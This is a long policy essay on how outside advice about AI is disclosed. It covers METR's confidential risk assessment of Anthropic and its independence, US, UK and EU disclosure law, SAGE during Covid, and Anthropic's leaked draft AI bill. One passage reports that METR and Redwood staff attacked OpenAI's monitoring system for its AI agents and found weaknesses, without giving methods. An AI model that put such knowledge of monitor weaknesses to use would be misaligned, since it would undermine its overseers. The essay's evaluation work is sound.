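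The Anthropic assessment falls well short of her standard, and METR more or less admits this, writing that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers therefore have to trust, based on METR's reputation, that it honestly reported what it saw and interpreted ambiguous data well. Its honesty is easier to vouch for, since METR has published many reviews and Anthropic's staff could contradict a false account. It is much harder to judge how well METR interpreted the evidence without seeing that evidence.

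Anthropic could publish the confidential evidence after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its meeting transcripts after five years. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026 will probably be worth much less to competitors in a few years. If Anthropic agreed to a release date now, METR would know that other experts would eventually check its work. But governments may have to decide what to do about accelerating AI research long before the release.

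### How independent is METR?

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. According to its website, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of the free tokens in the Anthropic assessment for data analysis. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

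METR is therefore under less financial pressure than a consultant paid by the client, but it can't do this kind of work unless companies give it access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

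METR is also working with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Like GovAI, it deals with both companies and the officials who oversee them. Its staff may know facts that would be useful to those officials but that they have promised to keep confidential.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic. In a post on X, Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation and alleged that METR depends on the value of Anthropic's shares. Bass says that Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic stock, now worth more than $7 billion, into the Good Ventures foundation, and that the foundation is the main funder of a network of AI safety groups. He argues that if Anthropic failed, METR's funders might fail too.

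Bass also claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's stated terms contradict this, and his own argument is about indirect support, not payment by Anthropic. Moskovitz could still have a financial interest in how an evaluator treats Anthropic. But to prove that METR depends on him, Bass would need to show how much of METR's income comes from him, and the post's figures are for the value of the stock. The argument is also hard to test. Bass says that alarming claims about AI help Anthropic by promoting its models, but a reassuring report would help it too, so any finding could count as evidence of bias.

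In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published this original review alongside an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the company had first submitted.

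METR nevertheless agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because of other evidence. Its review of the August report also agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic may have been right both times, but these cases show only that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning and wording. That is easier than telling a company that its models are too dangerous to use, and outsiders will learn more about METR's independence if it ever has to do so.

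### Evaluators inside the companies

In his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

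Anthropic put its proposal into practice a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

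Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. A repeatable test would let a second evaluator confirm a result even if the public could not see it. Much of the November assessment rested on interviews and judgement, so a second team with the same access might well reach a different number.

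OpenAI has tried a shorter arrangement, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They published their findings in October, including several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Visitors who leave after three weeks can't easily return to check the repairs, which is an argument for a permanent team.

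Cotra wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish what they find, instead of mainly checking whether companies' claims are true. She thinks those claims are still too vague to verify. Publication would also let companies learn safety methods from one another, which is legally and socially difficult in private, and would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Her proposal works well for safety methods that competitors ought to copy, but less well when competitors could also use the evidence to build powerful AI faster. Anthropic gave that reason for most of what it removed in November.

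The November assessment gave governments no special access to the confidential evidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for it on 27 November. White refused in a letter on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

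Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic could fairly answer that every extra copy makes a leak more likely. Even METR, which handles secrets from several competing companies, reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. If Anthropic agrees, the committee can judge whether METR interpreted the evidence well, but it will have to ask the public to trust its judgement as well as METR's.

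## What the law requires to be disclosed

Liam Byrne can press Anthropic for METR's confidential evidence because he chairs a parliamentary committee. Most people who want to see private advice can rely only on general disclosure laws, which legislators wrote mainly with official committees, professional lobbyists and government files in mind. A hypothetical memo helps show what these laws cover.

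Suppose that in December 2026 a US non-profit that spends $12 million a year writes an unsolicited six-page memo arguing that cloud providers should have to report very large AI training runs. One page describes weaknesses in how an unnamed cloud company screens its customers, based on what the company's staff explained in confidence. The non-profit marks the memo "confidential" and emails it to the US Department of Commerce, the White House, the UK's technology department, the European Commission and a large cloud company.

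### A US agency

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the US law that most directly governs outside advice to the government. An agency that sets up an advisory committee must file a charter for it, seek a balanced membership, send a federal officer to its meetings and normally open its meetings and papers to the public. The act covered the industry committee for which Amazon's security chief helped write a report against identity checks, so critics could read the committee's advice.

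The memo falls outside the Act because it comes from an organisation that already exists and runs itself. The Act applies to groups that the government establishes or "utilizes". Under the current rules, reissued in December 2025, the government utilizes a group only if officials exercise "actual management or control" over it (eCFR, *Federal Advisory Committee Management*, 2025). The rules also give examples of what the Act does not cover, including meetings with existing groups that have views to share and roundtables at which officials want each expert's individual opinion.

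An official could therefore hear from ten research groups in one afternoon without announcing it. If the official instead made those groups a standing panel and asked them to agree on recommendations, the Act would apply, and the public could normally inspect a memo sent to the panel.

Outsiders can work closely with a committee of officials without bringing it under the Act. The Sierra Club and Judicial Watch argued that energy lobbyists had in effect been members of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, whose formal members were all federal officials. In *In re Cheney* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote or a veto. By that test, a committee of officials would still be exempt if it adopted text written by a think tank.

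The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a better chance of seeing the memo. Commerce has to keep the memo if it documents the department's business, and anyone can request it, but Commerce does not have to publish it unprompted. Officials who are writing a rule may add outside submissions to the rule's public file, but that file does not exist until the rulemaking begins, and advice probably has the most influence before then. Someone who does not know the memo exists could still obtain it by requesting all the non-profit's correspondence with Commerce about cloud computing that month, but they would have to guess who the author was.

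FOIA's Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold "inter-agency or intra-agency" memos that would be privileged in court, including recommendations officials exchange before a decision. The leading case on advice from outsiders is *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). The Klamath Tribe had advised the Bureau of Indian Affairs on claims the bureau was making on its behalf in a dispute over scarce water in Oregon. An association of rival water users requested the documents containing this advice, and the government withheld them as internal advice.

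The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the government. It held that a document must be both privileged and from an agency to qualify for the exemption. Some appeals courts had treated hired consultants' reports as the agency's own, because such a consultant works much as an employee would, with obligations only "to truth and its sense of what good judgment calls for". The Court did not decide whether those courts were right. Even under their approach, the tribe could not qualify, because it was arguing for water that other people also needed.

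Commerce probably could not withhold the non-profit's memo under Exemption 5, because no one asked for the memo. In *Jobe v. NTSB* (2021), the Fifth Circuit explained that the consultant rule protects outside experts "whose input the agency has solicited". Commerce could still black out emails in which its own officials discussed the memo, so a requester would learn what the non-profit recommended but not whether officials took it seriously.

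If a Commerce official had asked for the same six pages, the department would have a much stronger case for withholding them. According to Department of Justice training material, unpaid volunteers can be consultants, as can paid contractors. In *Jobe*, which arose from the crash of a sightseeing helicopter in Hawaii, the court accepted that representatives of the aircraft's manufacturer and operator could be consultants to the accident investigators, even though those companies had a stake in the findings. But the law is not settled. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 5* notes that only some appeals courts accept the consultant rule, and Miller (2024) argued in the Fordham Law Review for a narrower reading than most of them have adopted.

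Under *Klamath*, the case for withholding a non-profit's advice is weaker the more the non-profit or its donors stand to gain at someone else's expense. But a requester can use this argument only after finding out about those interests.

Commerce would have a better chance of withholding the page about the cloud company's screening, because Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Here the information came second-hand, so the outcome is less certain. The non-profit's policy argument is not commercial information, so that exemption would not cover it. When agencies cannot release all of a document, they must consider releasing part of it, according to the Department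 of Justice's guide to FOIA. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure.

### Lobbying and charity filings

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations to report what they spend on lobbying Congress and senior executive officials, including about regulations. A non-profit must register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both thresholds took effect in January 2025.

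An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials covered by the Act more than once and spend at least 20% of their working time over three months (about 13 working days) on lobbying. A researcher who spends eight days on this memo and emails it once to each recipient would not reach the 20% threshold. An email to an ordinary civil servant does not count as a lobbying contact.

Even if the non-profit had to register, its filings would not include the memo. The quarterly reports give total spending, the subjects and the agencies contacted, but not the names of the officials or what the lobbyists told them. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* used the spending totals to calculate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier.

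US charity law restricts lobbying only on legislation. A charity may not make such lobbying a substantial part of its activities, but many charities can choose a spending limit instead of this vague test. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its charitable work in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. For a charity that spends $12 million, the limit is $750,000.

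The memo would not count against that allowance, because tax law does not treat an agency's rule as legislation. If the non-profit sent a senator a memo supporting a particular bill, the cost would normally count, unless the memo was a full and fair analysis of the issue or technical advice that a committee had requested in writing. The public copy of the non-profit's tax return gives its total spending on lobbying but can leave out donors' names.

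The Lobbying Disclosure Act has a similar exception for written answers to an official's request for specific information. Under the three laws together, a short request from an official can keep the same six pages out of the lobbying reports and make them easier to withhold under FOIA. Each exception is reasonable on its own, since experts should not have to register as lobbyists for answering a government's questions. But officials choose whom to ask, and RAND's main defence of its work on the 2023 executive order was that policymakers had asked for it.

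US law also bars former officials for life from representing anyone before the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter they worked on, and it bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least a year. It mostly doesn't restrict behind-the-scenes advice, so a former official could help write a memo to the government as long as someone else sent it.

### The White House

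FOIA applies to only part of the White House. According to the Department of Justice's guide, people can request records from offices with substantial authority of their own, such as the Office of Management and Budget and the White House science office. They cannot request records from the president's immediate staff or the National Security Council, because the job of both is to advise and assist the president.

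Whether the public can request advice under FOIA therefore depends on which office received it. BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Anyone can use FOIA to ask the Treasury for advice it received about that rule, but nobody can use it to get the same advice from the council.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 applies to the council and the president's staff. They must preserve the records they create or receive in their official work, and the National Archives takes over those records when the president leaves office. The public must then wait five years for access, and the president can restrict some categories for up to 12 years (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, 2026).

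If Trump leaves office in January 2029, the public could first ask for the memo in January 2034, and a restriction could last until January 2041. For the drafts that RAND reportedly gave Biden's White House, the dates are January 2030 and January 2037. After the waiting period, the archivists can no longer withhold records under FOIA's exemption for deliberation, although current and former presidents can still claim executive privilege.

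In 2026 it became uncertain whether White House staff had to preserve such records. On 1 April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch usually treats as binding, declared the Act unconstitutional. According to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026), a statement by American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, the White House made preservation voluntary the next day. It also told staff not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances.

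On 20 May, Judge John Bates ordered White House offices to comply with the Presidential Records Act in full. His order, *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (2026), took effect on 26 May. It does not bind Trump or Vice President Vance personally, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*.

For nearly eight weeks, White House staff who followed the guidance could have discarded a memo like this one. Officials were probably drafting Trump's June order on AI security during that time. The public does not know whether they discarded any outside advice about it.

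The Office of Legal Counsel argued that presidents owned their papers until the 1970s, that the Constitution gives Congress no power to regulate those papers, and that the Act expands Congress's access at the president's expense. The Congressional Research Service replied that the Supreme Court upheld a similar law about Nixon's papers in 1977, that the Constitution lets Congress make rules for federal property, and that the Act gives Congress no right to a sitting president's records. The last reply seems particularly strong, because most of the Act is about keeping records, not giving them to Congress.

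The government appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the judges pressed the government's lawyer hard about the limits of the president's authority over his papers. No ruling appears to have followed the 16 October hearing. *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the case could still reach the Supreme Court.

### A UK department

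Anyone can ask the UK's technology department for the memo under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work.

Unlike the American exemption for deliberation, section 35 of the British Act protects information about the formulation of government policy whoever wrote it, so it could cover an outsider's unsolicited memo. But the department must release the memo unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The case for secrecy usually weakens once ministers have announced their decision. The British test is probably better suited to think tanks, because it depends on the harm and benefit of disclosure rather than on whether the author resembles an employee.

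To withhold the memo as information received in confidence, the department would have to show that someone could successfully sue over its release; marking it "confidential" would not be enough. A lawsuit would be more likely to succeed over the page about the cloud company than over the policy argument. A separate exemption for commercial interests might also protect that page, subject to the same public interest test as section 35.

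Departments regularly publish lists of the outside meetings of ministers and their most senior officials, usually with the name of the organisation and a few words about the subject. These lists cover only meetings, so the emailed memo would not appear. If a minister invited the non-profit to discuss it, the public would learn that they had met, but probably not that there was a memo.

The UK's lobbying register is much narrower than the American one. Under a 2014 law, it covers consultant lobbyists, who are paid to contact ministers or departments' top civil servants on behalf of a client. A think tank that sends its own memo does not have to register, and neither do employees who lobby for their own company.

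### Rishi Sunak and Anthropic

Former UK ministers must seek advice before taking most outside jobs within two years of leaving office, and the government publishes that advice. One published letter gives a rare official account of private advice to an AI company. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) wrote to the former prime minister Rishi Sunak about a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), Sunak compared the role to an internal think tank. He would offer the company's leaders his views on the economy and geopolitics, but not on specific UK policies, and would donate his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

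The committee saw two main risks. Sunak might have confidential information that would help Anthropic, and the company might gain unfair access to government through him. The committee found the first risk limited because he had left office 14 months earlier and a new government had changed the policy. He had met Anthropic only in larger gatherings, including a May 2023 roundtable with its chief executive, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. These facts came from Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office, and the letter describes no independent investigation.

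ACOBA set several conditions for the two years after Sunak left office in July 2024. He could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf, use his contacts to influence policy or advise on bids for government contracts. These conditions expired in July 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no time limit, and a separate rule forbids MPs from lobbying for pay.

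Anthropic assured the committee that other senior staff, such as its policy team, would deal with the government, but those employees do not have to join the lobbying register. The public therefore knows more about a job that was not supposed to influence UK policy than about the staff who are employed to influence it.

ACOBA could publish its advice but could not punish anyone who ignored it. The government abolished it in October 2025, weeks after the Sunak letter. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those of senior officials. The government said it would also ask ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance pay. These changes strengthen the system, but it still covers only people leaving government. When a research fellow joins a ministry from a think tank,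 no one publishes an equivalent letter about the think tank's interests.

### The European Commission

The Commission's rules come closest to covering a think tank's memo. The EU's Transparency Register, which the Commission shares with the European Parliament and the Council, is for anyone who tries to influence EU policy, including think tanks. Its rules list policy papers among the relevant activities. A non-profit that registers must give its budget and main sources of funding, and name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its budget. An official reading the memo could therefore look up the non-profit's largest donors, which US charity filings would not reliably reveal.

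In practice, groups have to register to meet senior Commission staff but not to email them, so the non-profit could send its memo without registering. In January 2025 the Commission extended this requirement, which had covered meetings with commissioners, their advisers and heads of department, to meetings with all staff in management roles. It also began to publish minutes of these meetings. As in the United States, answers to a direct request for facts, data or expertise are exempt.

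Regulation 1049/2001 gives a right to see EU documents, including those the Commission receives as well as those it writes. Before making a decision, the Commission can withhold the memo if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. After the decision, this exception covers only opinions for internal use, so it should no longer protect a memo from outside. The Commission could still withhold the page about the cloud company to protect commercial interests, and would normally consult the non-profit before releasing anything.

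All this depends on the Commission keeping the memo. Its rules require staff to register documents that contain important information of more than short-lived value, which leaves room for judgement. In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for The New York Times, which had asked for text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had said it had none, and the court ruled that it had to give a credible explanation of why it could not find them. The ruling does not require the Commission to keep every message, but it makes it somewhat harder for the Commission to lose advice sent by text message without explaining why.

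### A cloud company

A cloud company normally has no duty to record the memo, publish it or show it to anyone who asks. According to a Department of Justice reference guide, FOIA does not give access to records held by private businesses. The British and EU laws also apply mainly to public bodies. These laws rest on the principle that people have a claim on the records of a government that acts in their name and spends their money, which does not extend to a company's correspondence.

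Lobbying law covers contact with officials, so it does not require disclosure of a memo that a non-profit writes for a company. If the company paid for the memo, the non-profit's tax return would include the fee in its income but need not name the client. A confidentiality agreement might also prevent the non-profit from publishing the memo. Outsiders could see it only through voluntary publication, a leak or a legal demand. A court can order a company to produce documents in a lawsuit, and a congressional committee can subpoena them, but someone first has to suspect that they exist.

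The principle is less convincing when a company's private decisions work like public rules. A large cloud provider that changes how it screens customers may affect more AI developers than a minor regulation does. California took a small step toward disclosure with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires the largest AI developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks from their new models. The law applies to these companies as developers, so it would not cover a memo about cloud customers.

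In this example, the easiest way to learn what the cloud company had read would be to ask Commerce for its copy.

### How much secrecy does deliberation need?

The strongest argument for protecting an outsider's memo is that it can serve the same purpose as an internal one. A ministry with 50 AI specialists can test ideas in private because its own staff write the analysis, but a ministry with none has to ask outsiders. If their answers were always public, the second ministry could not test ideas in private. Judge Hawkins made a related argument in his dissent when the *Klamath* case was before the appeals court. He would have considered a document's role in the agency's decision rather than its source.

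Early disclosure may also push advice into phone calls, which leave no record to release even after the decision. In *Klamath*, the Supreme Court reasoned that an employee or a typical consultant has no interest of their own to advance. That is a good reason to treat some outsiders differently, but it is less persuasive for a disinterested expert who works at a university.

The strongest argument on the other side is that an influential adviser can lawfully avoid every disclosure requirement. Suppose an official at the National Security Council phones the non-profit and asks for specific information on how a cloud reporting rule could work, and the non-profit replies with draft text. No advisory committee is involved, the reply would probably not count as lobbying, a rule is not legislation, and FOIA does not apply to the council. The public could not request the text until 2034, years after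 companies had started to comply.

Nobody in this example has broken a rule, so an inquiry or a whistleblower would have no misconduct to expose. If the government published a draft rule, companies could comment on it, but they would not know whose reasoning they were answering.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because candour depends mostly on keeping the content of advice private for a while. It rarely requires hiding that a particular non-profit sent a memo about cloud regulation, unless that fact would itself reveal something secret. A public log listing the author, date and subject of outside advice would let people request the content later. The Commission already publishes similar information about meetings, but none of the five recipients has to do so for memos.

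For the unsolicited memo, the main rules are as follows.

| Recipient | What it must record | What it publishes without a request | What a request could reach | What could block the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | The memo, if it documents official business | Usually nothing | Probably most of the memo | Exemption 4 for the page on customer screening, and Exemption 5 for officials' own comments |
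| National Security Council or the president's staff | The memo, under the Presidential Records Act and the May 2026 court order | Nothing | Nothing until January 2034 | FOIA does not apply before then. Later, restrictions until 2041 or executive privilege |
| UK technology department | Records it needs for its work, with those of lasting value going to the National Archives | Nothing about an email, but a list of ministers' meetings | The memo | Policy formulation, confidence or commercial interests |
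| European Commission | Documents with important information that is not short-lived | Nothing about an email, but details of managers' meetings with registered groups | The memo | Harm to decision-making before the decision, or commercial interests |
| Cloud company | Normally nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because the public has no right to ask | The company can simply refuse |

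## What changed when closed advice was published

In 2020 the UK government gradually released the scientific advice it was receiving on Covid-19, under pressure from MPs, journalists and scientists. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Both were written to be read in private, at least at first, so they give some idea of what outsiders find when such material is published.

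Neither adviser was an independent research organisation. The British advice came from a committee that the government convened and ran, so its lessons for private research groups are indirect. Anthropic has an interest in the wording of its own bill, which would regulate the company.

### SAGE during Covid-19

The academics and government scientists on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advise ministers during a crisis. The group's existence was public, but the government did not say who attended its meetings for the first three months of the pandemic. The dates below come from official releases and press reports.

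| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January | SAGE holds its first meeting on the new virus |
| 20 March | The government publishes a first batch of SAGE's papers |
| 23 March | The prime minister, Boris Johnson, announces a national lockdown |
| 24 April | The Guardian reports that Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, has attended SAGE meetings |
| 4 May | The government names the participants, except those who refused permission |
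| 29 May | The government publishes minutes of SAGE's meetings since January |

Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, explained the secrecy in an April letter to Greg Clark, the MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee. The agency that advises on protecting national infrastructure had recommended withholding members' names. Vallance wrote that this helped keep members safe and shielded them from lobbying that might bias their advice.

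Clark's committee and many scientists pressed for more openness. In March more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence behind "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions imposed too early. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which broadcast its first meeting online on the day the government released the names.

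The leak about Cummings damaged the argument that secrecy protected members from outside influence. Downing Street said he was not a member and had only listened and asked occasional questions. That may be true, but while the list was secret, nobody outside could ask the scientists in the room whether his presence had affected them.

SAGE's minutes came out nearly ten weeks after the lockdown began and contained claims that outsiders would have wanted to dispute at the time. On 13 March, SAGE had unanimously agreed that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. Many scientists outside the committee were then calling for much stricter measures, but they had to guess at the reasoning they were arguing against. Members of SAGE's behavioural subgroup said the idea of behavioural fatigue had not come from them.

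Two Commons committees concluded in October 2021 that ministers and their scientific advisers had shared a kind of groupthink in early 2020, and that someone should have challenged their approach more strongly. The public Covid-19 inquiry later recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice in future emergencies. Secrecy made it harder for outside critics to challenge the government's approach. Earlier publication might still not have brought an earlier lockdown, because ministers could have ignored those critics.

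Later in the year, publication had a more immediate effect. On 21 September SAGE advised ministers to consider a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. Johnson chose a system of regional restrictions instead and announced it on 12 October. The government released the September minutes that evening, and the next day the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit-breaker and cited SAGE. The three-week delay still left time for political debate about the decision, but the virus had been spreading throughout.

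The same episode is the best available evidence on whether publication made advisers less candid. By September, SAGE's members knew that the public would read their minutes, and they still recommended something the government did not want to do. However, the minutes record agreed positions without attributing views to individuals, so they would not show whether a scientist had kept a doubt quiet. Nobody seems to have compared SAGE's discussions before and after publication, as researchers did with the Federal Reserve's transcripts.

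Other channels of advice stayed closed when SAGE's was published. On 20 September, the day before SAGE met, Johnson heard privately from several scientists, including two Oxford academics who opposed further lockdowns. The public learned of this later, from press reports and evidence to the inquiry. The new rules for SAGE did not apply to those academics, who were in much the same position as a think tank giving an oral briefing.

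Vallance's concern for advisers' safety was reasonable. A man grabbed Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park in June 2021, and Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, told the inquiry that people had threatened his family. The journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. But Whitty and Van-Tam were famous from televised briefings, and Nature's respondents had all chosen to speak publicly. These cases don't show that being named on a list of participants put anyone in danger, though they suggest that an adviser may need protection once the public connects them with an unpopular policy.

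### Anthropic's confidential bill

Anthropic's bill became public much more abruptly. Politico had three sources who knew about the company's efforts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). It also obtained and published the draft, so outsiders could read the wording instead of relying on those sources. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic then confirmed the document was genuine.

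The ideas in the draft were already public. In June, Anthropic had published its Advanced AI Framework alongside an essay by Dario Amodei that called for mandatory testing of powerful models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

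Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the same subject that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026) gives the fullest comparison in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The table lists the main objections and Cimino's replies.

| Provision in Anthropic's draft | Objection | Cimino's reply |
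|---|---|---|
| To block a model, the Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which does not defer to the department or to evaluators | The court must consider the harm that blocking would cause, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available | The standard should prevent abuse without being so high that nobody uses the power. Open to discussion |
| The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The threshold is too high | It comes from California law, but it is probably time to reconsider it |
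| Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. AI companies may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | Evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks | States should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators |
| Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI, and states may not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | A dangerous model could become harder to stop than it is now | Anthropic will rewrite the wording |

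The draft covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding state rules should at least be adaptable.

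Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would override California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but not child-safety laws. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is better than the Act on companies' security and on the risks of models escaping control or automating AI research. Where the draft differed from the Act, critics were angered mainly by its lack of any licensing for evaluators and by the obstacles it created to blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

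The dispute about courts reflects a disagreement about how regulators behave. Amodei later argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because it never has to justify its decisions, whereas one that has to persuade a court will be more rigorous. Cimino compared the proposal to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with a powerful AI model might be impossible to undo. He therefore thought the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that the government's only source of inside information might be an evaluator chosen by the company.

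The leak showed that Anthropic's private draft differed from its public position on state laws. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company had told Congress not to block state regulation without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Within three days of the leak, Cimino promised to revise the draft to "better match the intentions" of the company's framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough". Cimino promised changes only on state laws, including their role in regulating whether a company can shut down its models, and offered further discussion of the other points.

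Seven weeks later, Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text. On 1 December Amodei made another public appeal for federal rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the appeal had a chilly reception outside the company. On 7 December he answered critics of the bill in a long post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei conceded that the wording on state laws was too broad and that his staff should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, but he was unsure whether Anthropic would draft new legislative language.

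Amodei also said that he had never read the draft. If it had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he wrote, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to legislators and probably presented the text in public. This fits the Federal Reserve finding that people prepare more carefully when they expect an audience. But Amodei was explaining away an embarrassment, and in October an Anthropic spokesperson had defended the same draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Whatever Anthropic intended, a congressional office reading the draft could not have known that the company's chief executive had never read it.

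The leak probably improved the debate, but it was a poor way to do so. It depended on someone with access passing on the document, and Cimino said that the press had received "a version" of the text, so the offices may have seen other versions. The leak may also have discouraged written advice. Amodei suggested that an informal framework that legislators could borrow from might work better than draft text. The framework would be easy to examine if published, but if staff explained it to legislators in private conversations, there would be less to leak or request.

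The FRONTIER Act shows that draft text on AI policy can circulate openly. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft in early June, and a safety group soon complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two legislators introduced the bill the following month. Legislators expect public criticism of their bills, but a company or think tank that helps them may have less reason to invite it.

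### Which remedies would have helped?

The simplest remedy is to log each piece of outside advice publicly as soon as someone gives it, so that people know what to request. This has little downside unless the subject is secret or the author is at risk. Naming the organisation but not individual staff would address most of Vallance's concern about safety.

The SAGE case partly supports this remedy. Once people knew that Cummings had attended, they could question him and the scientists about it, and the committee kept working after the government published the names. This kind of disclosure would have helped less with Anthropic's draft. The company was already openly promoting its framework, so a register entry saying that it had sent legislators some text on AI safety would have surprised few people. Critics needed the wording itself, but they would at least have known to ask for it, and a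 refusal would have been informative.

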